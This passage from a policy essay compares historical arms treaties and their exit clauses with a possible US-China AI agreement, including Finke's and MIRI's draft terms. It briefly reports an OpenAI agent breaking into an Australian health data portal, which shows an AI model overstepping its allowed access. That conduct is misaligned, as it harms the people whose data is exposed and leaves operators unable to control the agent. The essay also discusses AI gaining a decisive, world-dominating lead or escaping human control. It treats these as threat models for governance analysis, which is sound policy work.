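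The treaty's rules gave them a reason to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the departing state is at war by then, when the war ends. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has to leave in peacetime.

Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly put civilians at risk. MAG also opposes them, though it accepts that Russia's neighbours have legitimate fears. About 160 states remain in the treaty. Most of them are unlikely to be invaded, and their restraint does not depend on the five departing states. A two-party treaty, by contrast, ends when either party withdraws.

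### What the larger studies found

Three studies examine more than a handful of famous failures. William Lippert and Jordan Becker asked when the stronger side in a rivalry agrees to a smaller military lead. Their study, in Lippert's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (2025), covers 29 European agreements from 1919 to 2015. Most limit conventional weapons, and the list includes peace treaties, ceasefires and the INF Treaty.

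For each agreement, the researchers assessed whether the stronger side expected the wider international order to be stable, whether it regarded the existing military balance as dangerously unstable, and whether it was short of resources. They used these answers to predict whether that side would accept a reduced lead, and were right in 23 cases.

| Was the stronger side short of resources? | Agreements | Lead reduced | Balance kept |
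|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| No | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 29 | 7 | 22 |

No agreement made the weaker side the stronger one. States usually write the existing balance into a treaty, and they are more likely to give up part of a lead when keeping it would strain their resources. Lippert and Becker proposed that a shortage of resources was necessary for such a concession. The general pattern supports their proposal, but the two exceptions in the table suggest that a shortage is not always necessary.

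The study measures the balance at the time of signing, so it cannot show whether an agreement needs that balance to stay constant. Lippert and Becker leave open whether agreements that change the balance last longer. They point out that the balance can shift even when every party complies, because no agreement covers every weapon. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) left out stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, whose effectiveness few people understood at the time.

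Some of the results depend on debatable coding. The Washington treaty counts as a reduced lead because Britain accepted equality with the United States. For Japan and the United States, the treaty came closer to preserving the existing balance, and a study of that rivalry might have coded it the other way. Lippert and Becker also coded the stronger side as not short of resources when it signed the London treaty of 1930, a few months after the stock market crash. If they had coded a shortage, their theory would have predicted a reduced lead, which did not occur, and would have made seven wrong predictions instead of six.

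*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert, 2024) examines which agreements succeed. It covers 22 agreements and uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. The four conditions it considers are a rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's whole forces, a demilitarised area, and an independent body with authority to carry out the agreement. The success score depends mostly on how long an agreement lasted.

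| What happened to the agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| Lasted up to 10 years | 0 |
| Lasted 10 to 20 years | 0.4 |
| Lasted more than 20 years, then broke down | 0.6 |
| Still works, became a similar agreement, or is no longer needed | 1 |

Thirteen agreements had a success score of 1. One combination of conditions that led to failure was a great-power rivalry and limits on national forces, with no demilitarised area or independent body. It fits the two London naval treaties (counted as one case, which scored 0), the Anglo-German naval agreement (0), the INF Treaty (0.6) and the CFE Treaty (0.4). Their average score is 0.25.

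Agreements about particular places did much better, even when great powers were involved. The 1921 convention that kept the Åland Islands, in the Baltic Sea, demilitarised has outlasted the Second World War, the Cold War and the Soviet Union. So have the rules for Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. Such agreements leave a country free to increase its forces elsewhere, so it can grow stronger without breaking them.

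This pattern fits Lippert's argument that shifts in power endanger treaties that fix the size of rival forces, but the study does not measure how the balance changed after signing. The four failures also lacked an independent body, so the data cannot show which condition mattered more. Agreements in Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine had the same coding on all four conditions in the main analysis, yet the first two scored 1 on the outcome and the last scored 0, so something outside the four conditions must have made the difference.

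The scoring favours agreements that were meant to be permanent. The 1930 London treaty's main limits lasted the six years they were meant to, but the treaty still contributed to a score of zero. New START ran for the full term it allowed, but would score only 0.4. The INF Treaty gets credit for more than thirty years, although Russia was testing its illegal missile after about twenty. The agreements imposed after the Second World War score 1, even though Lippert writes that the Cold War largely negated them.

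The study's online appendix also differs from the main analysis on whether three agreements, including the one governing the Turkish Straits, created demilitarised areas. Using the appendix's answers would change the successful combinations but not the great-power failures.

Combining Lippert's two datasets gives a rough answer to the question the first study left open. The sixteen agreements that kept the existing balance have an average success score of 0.74, and the six that reduced the stronger side's lead average 0.57. This might mean that treaties last longer when they match the distribution of power. But more than half of the sixteen are ceasefires or agreements about particular places, which could explain the difference just as well.

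In a 2022 study for CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed more than forty attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Building on lists by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, they grouped the factors that affect whether arms control succeeds into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible or destabilising states consider it. Feasibility depends on clear rules, the ability to comply and to verify compliance, and how many states must cooperate.

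They conclude that military value matters most, and that states rarely give up a weapon that offers a decisive advantage. Simple bans have usually worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some situations. An agreement's legal status has made little difference, because states comply mainly from fear that others will respond in kind. The desirability and feasibility of arms control can change, so an agreement may work for decades and then collapse.

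Scharre and Lamberth define success as restraint in what states actually do, and they judge each case without a numerical scale. They therefore call the INF Treaty successful during the Cold War, while Lippert groups it with the failures. They rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions". Someone who gave more weight to the Soviet programme could reasonably call the convention a failure for its first two decades.

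The paper's summary table lists the ABM, INF and CFE treaties as having "collapsed in multipolar world", meaning a world with several major powers. That entry includes the paper's explanation for the collapse, so it is not independent evidence that a shift in power ended the treaties. It also fits the ABM case poorly, because the United States had no rival of comparable overall strength in 2002.

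A direct test would follow many agreements year by year and record changes in the relative strength of their parties and of outside states they fear. Researchers could then compare the years in which agreements ended with all the years in which they survived. Vaynman's data would be a good place to start, though researchers would still have to decide whether a treaty counts as ended when it stays in force but a party secretly breaks it.

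## How would a decisive lead in AI compare with these shifts in power?

None of the power shifts that ended these treaties put one state in control of the others. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia could still have destroyed American cities. Some researchers think AI could produce a larger shift by giving one state a decisive lead, meaning a technological advantage large enough for it to prevail over all rivals and keep them from catching up.

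The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a project's "decisive strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom argued that whether the leading project gains this advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes decades, followers can copy each step. If it takes days or weeks, a leader with a few months' head start may finish before anyone else begins. If it takes months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

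An agreement could collapse over a lead much smaller than a decisive one, because a state may expect to do better outside the agreement long before it could dominate other states.

### How AI could speed up AI research

To improve an AI system, researchers think of a change, write the code, test it on expensive chips and interpret the results. AI systems already do part of this work. If they could do nearly all of it, a company could run thousands of copies day and night and use their discoveries to build better ones. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".

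Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a company needs 12 months to double what its AI can do with a given number of chips. If better AI makes each doubling take a fifth less time than the last, six doublings take about 44 months. If each doubling takes a quarter longer than the last because the easy improvements have run out, six take about 135 months.

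### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

By another measure, the top American and Chinese models appear close. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, cited by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), compared them on a website where people choose the better of two answers. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464, so users would prefer the American answer about 55 per cent of the time. But people judging short answers may not notice a large difference in how well two models handle a week of research.

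China was ahead on one measure of use, traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. American models had 76 per cent of that traffic in September 2025, but according to Huxiu, Chinese models were handling about three times as much as American ones a year later. This is weak evidence of who has the most capable model, because much of the world's AI use does not go through OpenRouter and developers often choose a model for its low price.

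The American advantage in chips is probably larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, so he had reason to emphasise the gap. A state with more chips can train larger models and run more copies of them, even if its rival's best model is nearly as good.

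Companies may keep their strongest models private, so outsiders who compare only released models could miss a sudden increase in the American lead or a Chinese model that had closed the gap.

### What seven months could become

If AI progressed five times faster than it does today, a lead that stayed at seven months would equal 35 months of progress at today's speed. Thirty-five months before December 2026 was January 2024, when the best public systems were mostly chatbots that could not work alone for long.

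The lead would grow this much only if the follower sped up later than the leader. The table shows four invented cases, each starting with a seven-month lead. It gives the position a year after the leader's progress could first speed up.

| Who speeds up fivefold | Lead, in months of progress at today's speed | How long ago the leader was where the follower is now |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 7 months |
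| Both at once | 7 | 1.4 months |
| The leader, then the follower seven months later | 35 | 7 months |
| Only the leader | 55 | 11 months |

The third case is likely if each side relies on its own best AI for research, because the follower must then reach the level at which the leader's progress sped up. The second is more likely if the follower can buy, copy or steal the AI that does the research. The same technical advance could therefore multiply the lead or shrink it to a few weeks.

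### Why a lead might not be decisive or last

Copying has narrowed the gap before. Researchers publish results and change employers, and some companies release models that anyone can download. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Huxiu reports that in September 2026 the American side accused six Chinese companies of doing this. Distillation works only after the leader has made the better model available to users.

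Theft could close the gap faster. A trained model is a set of files, so a spy who copied them would give the follower the full result of the leader's training. The follower would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth as many as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. The leader could also keep improving its own version.

The leader would face physical limits too. An AI system may suggest a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each needs time on a limited supply of chips, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. Turning research into military strength takes longer still, because it also requires testing and manufacturing weapons. Advanced robots might eventually shorten this, but the leader would have to build them first.

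Nuclear deterrence is the hardest obstacle for a country leading in AI. To dominate a nuclear power, the leader would have to stop nearly all of its weapons. If a rival had 600 warheads, about as many as China has, and a first strike and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of them, six would still arrive. AI might help to find submarines and mobile launchers or disrupt an enemy's communications, but the leader could not fully test these capabilities together before relying on them.

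These limits make a quick decisive lead less likely, but they do not rule one out. A leader might also gain enough economic and political influence to get its way without attacking anyone. Expectations also matter for an agreement, because a state that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead has reason to act, even if the lead would have been temporary.

### The historical patterns applied to AI

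A state that pulled far ahead in AI might leave an agreement openly, as the United States left the ABM Treaty. A rival that had fallen behind would find it as hard to respond as Russia did, but could be less sure that its nuclear deterrent kept it safe. Leaving gave the United States little immediate advantage because its missile defences were not ready, whereas an AI leader might already have the chips and research it needed. Even with the same six months' notice, rivals could therefore have much less time than Russia did to respond before the leader gained an advantage.

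Civilian use also weakens a legislature's power to restrain expansion. Congress could limit missile defence by refusing to fund it, but AI companies get money from customers and investors, so a government that abandoned a limit on AI would not have to ask its legislature for the whole cost of expanding. Keeping the limit would also cost the economy something each year, whereas limiting battleships saved states money.

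The lead would also belong to private developers, whose wishes may differ from their government's. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they were slowing AI development in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). President Trump played down the need for a slowdown and said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Japan's navy, which held the weapons, pressed its government to leave the naval treaties, whereas these two leading American developers have called for more restraint than their government wants. But Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that the rules they propose would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet, and that other American technology leaders disagree with them.

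A follower might stay in an agreement and cheat, as Germany and Russia did. Civilian data centres would offer better cover than Germany's flying schools and fertiliser plants, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. An AI developer could also rent computing power abroad, much as Germany trained pilots at Lipetsk, where Allied inspectors could not go. The United States already worries about this, and on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to large data centres overseas, as EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) describes.

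The comparison with Germany fails on speed and government control. Germany evaded its limits for more than a decade before it had a large army, and the Allies had many chances to respond. A single secret AI project might matter much sooner. A company might also break a limit without its government knowing, or without realising it. *中美AI “拐点”？* (Chen Gehui, 2026), the text of a Chinese state television programme, recounts how an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026. OpenAI found out in August and told Australia on 10 September. No treaty covered that incident, but a government could hardly report a violation before the company responsible had noticed it.

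Japan left the naval treaties partly because its leaders thought it could compete if there were no limits. China might leave an AI agreement for a similar reason if its chipmakers were catching up and the agreement held it to a smaller share of computing power. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the American chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own, which would be consistent with a plan to catch up. Like the Japanese admirals, Chinese leaders might resent an unequal ratio even if they did not expect to reach an equal one.

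Japan's admirals could count American ships and knew roughly how long new ones would take to build. AI researchers, by contrast, can find a cheaper way to train a model within months, so a follower might catch up without matching the leader's chips, or might wrongly believe that it could. A follower that expected to fall hopelessly behind might sabotage the leader's data centres or attack before the lead became decisive. Japanese officials reasoned this way about American shipbuilding in 1941.

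China's missiles weakened the INF Treaty because China was not a party to it. A third state could weaken an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way. The concern also arises between companies. ABC News reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced his company's slowdown, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

A state outside the agreement could copy AI faster than China built its missile force, but it would need large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. For now, this makes a surprise from such a state less likely, even though software is easy to copy. The risk would grow if more efficient training methods let a small data centre do what only the largest can do today.

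### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up under international control. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June. A new international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and could inspect any country. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

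The Soviet Union objected to this order of steps. It would have had to open its territory and give up its bomb project first, then trust the United States to disarm. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not have finished learning. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto. His plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could reliably check for a secret Soviet bomb.

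Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step, which is an almost pure commitment problem. The trade-off between transparency and security made the problem worse, because the authority's staff would have seen much of the Soviet Union, a closed country that wanted to hide its weaknesses. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

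The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy might have failed even if its sequence of steps had been fairer. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and the historian David Holloway argued in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted one even if the Americans had been more open with him. Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. A month earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953. American leaders had overestimated how long their lead would last, which weakened their reason to bargain while they had it.

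The American nuclear monopoly was not a decisive lead either, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Even so, the Soviet Union would not accept an arrangement that left the United States with knowledge the Soviets lacked. An AI leader that offered to share control would probably meet the same suspicion, since its researchers could not forget what they had learned.

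The American government owned the bomb and could offer it to others, but it would have to compel private companies to share their AI. The companies came closest to making such an offer themselves in September 2026, when Amodei spoke at the UN Security Council. He proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises. Pakistan replied that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about the Baruch Plan.

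### What governments have agreed

The United States and China first agreed to official talks on AI in 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in principle to renew the talks.

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, named after the White House's term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety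 channel* (2026).

A near miss may have encouraged the two governments to agree. Eight days before the agreement, CNN reported that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the report. Huxiu treats the story as the direct cause of the channel, but neither government has linked the story to the channel, and four months earlier they had already agreed to resume talks.

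It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, said in a broadcast published on 5 October that he understood it was. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Bessent said the two sides would share ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected them to discuss which risks count as major, how soon a country must report an incident, and what should happen if it does not. American officials had kept chip controls off the agenda.

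It is unclear whether the round took place. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as set for November and did not mention a meeting. Neither government appears to have published any results.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Xinhua's account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military use of AI. The declaration that both leaders signed with Putin that day, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026),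 does not mention AI.

The military understanding therefore rests on an American official's description. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Someone would have to decide which actions are major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds counts as human involvement. Even a precise rule would restrict only how armed forces use AI, leaving both countries free to develop more capable systems.

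Smaller groups of states have also made promises. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The call includes promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In July, China had launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

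None of these agreements limits AI development. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue carries no commitment to slow down. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, and he rejected global regulation on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Reuters reported that he also said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good, but he announced no specific ones.

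The incident channel most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit weapons, and the two governments did not cap their long-range missiles until nine years later. Today, the closest equivalent to a compute limit between the United States and China is the American restriction on chips, which applies only to China and was never accepted by it.

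## What exit terms would an AI agreement need?

No agreement yet limits how states develop AI, so exit terms for one are untested. Researchers who draft AI treaties borrow from the exit clauses of arms treaties, which are the closest models.

### Six exit clauses

The table adds the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 to five treaties from the earlier cases. Under the NPT, five states may keep nuclear weapons and every other member promises not to acquire them. The duration, notice period and required reasons come from the treaty texts.

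| Treaty | Duration | Notice period | Reasons required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | To 31 December 1936, then until two years after any party's notice | Two years | None | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, which ended the treaty for all five parties on 31 December 1936 |
| NPT | 25 years, then a vote; indefinite since 1995 | Three months, to all parties and the UN Security Council | Statement of extraordinary events | North Korea gave notice in 1993, halted it, and announced its exit in 2003; many members do not recognise the exit |
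| ABM | Unlimited | Six months | Statement of extraordinary events | The US gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002 |
| INF | Unlimited | Six months | Statement of extraordinary events | The US gave notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies | Unlimited | At least six months | None | The US gave notice on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November; Russia left in 2021; the others remain |
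| New START | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months | Statement of extraordinary events | Nobody used the clause; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), although Finke gives the period as six months.

Four of the treaties have nearly the same supreme interests clause. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the NPT's version to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters added a requirement that a departing state inform the Security Council and give its reasons. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that a member may not leave at any time and for any reason. But under all four clauses, the departing state decides for itself whether its reasons are sufficient.

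North Korea showed how a state can exploit loose wording in a treaty's exit terms. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing an American and South Korean military exercise and a demand for special inspections, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). It halted its withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave almost at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a state that halts its withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

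A long notice period does not keep a determined state in a treaty. The Washington treaty had the longest notice period of the six, and it ended on the first date its terms allowed. The NPT has one of the shortest and has lost at most one of its roughly 190 members. Most of those members have no nuclear programme to protect, so the comparison does not show that short notice is better.

The notice period also restrained some states more than others. Japan waited for its notice under the Washington Treaty to run out before it began to build, and the United States did the same under the ABM Treaty. But the INF Treaty's notice period restrained neither the United States nor Russia, because both suspended their obligations on the day it began. An article putting the American case in The Moscow Times (2019) presented those six months as Russia's last chance, saying that the United States could revoke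 its notice if Russia returned to full compliance. Russia did not return to compliance before the six months ended.

Two of the treaties also required the parties to meet after one of them gave notice. The Washington treaty (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) called for a conference within a year. The London conference of December 1935 met that deadline, but Japan walked out. The Open Skies text, published by the Government of Canada, required a conference 30 to 60 days after notice, but the United States left anyway.

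Russia suspended New START instead of using its exit clause. Under that clause, Article XIV, printed in NTI's *New START Treaty*, a withdrawal would have ended the treaty in three months and freed the United States from its caps. The suspension stopped the inspections but left the caps legally in force. An AI agreement would also need a rule for suspension. It could treat a refusal of inspections as notice of withdrawal, so that the other parties could begin preparing at once.

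### Easy to sign, easy to leave

An exit clause makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government knows it can leave if the treaty begins to harm its interests. American defence officials insisted on one in the ABM Treaty for that reason. But a state has most reason to leave when it would gain by exceeding the treaty's limits, which is when those limits matter most. A treaty without an exit might restrain its members better, but the states whose restraint matters most might never join.

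Most negotiators accept the risk that a party will leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, describes exit clauses as pervasive. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) suggests why, using an economic model in which deeper cooperation affects the chance that a government will later leave. In the model, states should therefore commit to less than they would if exit were impossible, but not to so little that nobody would ever want to leave. By this reasoning, a compute limit that no party would be tempted to abandon would probably be too loose to do much good. However, the model concerns economic agreements, where states can usually recover from a partner's exit. If leaving an AI agreement could give one state a decisive lead, the others would have reason to accept a weaker agreement to lower the risk of exit.

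A long notice period may soften the dilemma by letting a state leave but making it wait. Peacock et al. (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, credit the political scientists Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau with the idea that long notice periods discourage free-riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A state that must keep complying for a year after giving notice gains less from leaving, and its partners have time to respond.

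The argument for long notice periods is stronger than the evidence. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, analysed the notice periods of 86 agreements. Finke calculates that four months would fall at the 28th percentile, so most of those agreements give more warning. The data cover what negotiators chose, but not whether longer notice prevented exits. Negotiators may ask for long notice when they fear that someone will leave, which would make it look ineffective even if it helped.

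Other work by Koremenos covers alternatives to exit. She finds that uncertainty leads states to choose fixed terms, which would favour a fixed term for an AI agreement because the benefits are very uncertain. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, part of a later book based on a random sample of 234 agreements, Koremenos (2016) also considers clauses that release a state from some obligations without ending its membership.

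A state that leaves a treaty lawfully still faces diplomatic consequences. The political scientist Averell Schmidt used data on all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that withdrawal damages a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which ratify fewer agreements with it afterwards. In 1966, France's allies were angry when it left a NATO agreement on the status of foreign forces, even though they had known of its plans. Such damage might deter a state from leaving a minor treaty, but it would matter little to a state that expected to gain a decisive lead.

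### Finke's five years and four months

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. The parties would raise this limit in steps as they became better able to manage the risks. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption of society and AI systems that escape human control. The parties would have to accept the conditions. If they had not done so after five years, they could agree to extend the limits for two more years or let the agreement end.

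Finke leaves the conditions for later because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. A panel of experts might judge that the risks had fallen, but governments might not accept its judgement. A long period without serious AI incidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one. The precedent is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, in which states promised research. They agreed on binding limits two years later. Finke puts the limits first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

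A party could also leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke bases the four months on the danger that a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take twelve. A member that gave notice when construction began could leave the agreement by the time the outsider could start training.

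This works only if members notice the construction immediately. If they took two months to find it, the outsider would be ready two months before members were free of the agreement. Finke also warns that construction may become faster, and that the calculation assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could track chips well enough to predict it, a longer notice period would be safe.

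The same terms would do little to hold a leader that wanted to leave because it expected to win. It could cite almost any rival project as its extraordinary event. A limit on training does not by itself stop a state from buying chips or building data centres, so the leader could prepare during the four-month notice period and start a huge training run the day it was free. Rivals that gave notice a day after the leader would be free a day after it, but they would still have fewer chips. They could build a large data centre in four months only if they matched the record for construction speed and already had the chips to put in it.

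The leader might not need the exit clause. Near the end of the five years, it could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and the agreement would lapse, as New START did. Finke recognises part of this problem, noting that developers confident that the limits would not be renewed could use the time before expiry to prepare.

Finke would leave out the exit clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty allowed countries to leave from the end of 1936, so it is better evidence for a period in which nobody may leave than for a treaty with no exit at all. The Paris climate agreement also makes countries wait three years before they can give a year's notice. The United States left once that time was up, later rejoined, and then gave notice again.

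### How much progress fits into a notice period?

Suppose again that AI is advancing five times as fast as it does today. A six-month notice period would then cover 30 months of progress at today's speed. Thirty months before December 2026 was June 2024, three months before OpenAI released its first model trained to reason through problems step by step.

| Notice period | Where it comes from | Progress at five times today's pace, in months of today's progress |
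|---|---|---|
| 3 months | NPT, New START | 15 |
| 4 months | Finke | 20 |
| 6 months | ABM, INF, Open Skies | 30 |
| 12 months | MIRI draft treaty | 60 |
| 24 months | Washington treaty | 120 |

The compute limit would slow the parties that obeyed it, so the last column applies to states that were not obeying it, such as one outside the agreement, a secret violator, or a party that suspended its obligations on the day it gave notice of withdrawal.

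Faster AI progress makes it harder to choose a notice period. A member threatened by an outsider would want a shorter period, because in six months of waiting it could fall behind by 30 months of progress at today's pace. The states that a leader was about to leave behind would want a longer one, because they would still have only six months to negotiate, find chips and connect new power supplies, which AI might not speed up much.

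An AI agreement would benefit from separate rules for outsiders and for withdrawal. It could deal with outsiders through an escalator clause, like the one in the 1936 naval treaty, and require long notice before a party withdraws. To stop a leading state from using a weak outsider as an excuse to exceed the limits, the parties could define the clause's trigger in advance, for example as a certain number of advanced chips under one state's control.

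### The MIRI draft and the leaver's chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a much stricter treaty. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement of unlimited duration led by the United States and China. Besides capping training, the agreement would restrict research and keep large groups of chips in monitored facilities.

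Like the ABM Treaty, Article XV of the draft would let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice. During that period, the treaty's technical body and the members of its executive council, at first only the United States and China, would certify that the party will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. The party would have to permanently disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the council approves. A cluster is any set of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also cover facilities much smaller than the largest data centres.

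Under the draft, a state that had left could still face "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a state to surrender its chips goes beyond any withdrawal clause they readily found. They cite North Korea as a warning, because sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme after it left the NPT.

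The draft handles the threat from outsiders differently from Finke's proposal. A member facing a fast-growing outsider would gain nothing by leaving, since it would lose its chips. It would have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider. If the coalition failed, an honest member would be worse off under the draft than under Finke's terms, because it would be bound for a year and then lose its chips.

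### Would a state ready to leave surrender its chips?

A leader that wants to leave an AI agreement usually wants to use its chips, so surrendering them would remove its reason for leaving. Suppose the leader gets a benefit of 3 a year from the agreement, and would get 6 a year outside with its chips or 1 without them. If it expects to surrender the chips, as Article XV requires, it compares 3 with 1 and stays. If it expects to keep them, it compares 3 with 6 minus any losses the other states can impose. Article XV then keeps the leader in the agreement only if those losses would exceed 3 a year, so its effect depends on enforcement.

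The United States would be especially hard to compel. It has more advanced chips than any other country and nuclear weapons to deter an attack on its data centres. It would also be one of the first two members of the council that decided where its chips went. China could object, but American officials could reply that no government preparing to compete would send its best equipment to a place its rival had approved.

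A weaker state might comply if it had few chips and depended on trade with the coalition, because the threat of sanctions could outweigh anything it might gain from AI. The clause would therefore work best against weaker states, whose exit would matter least.

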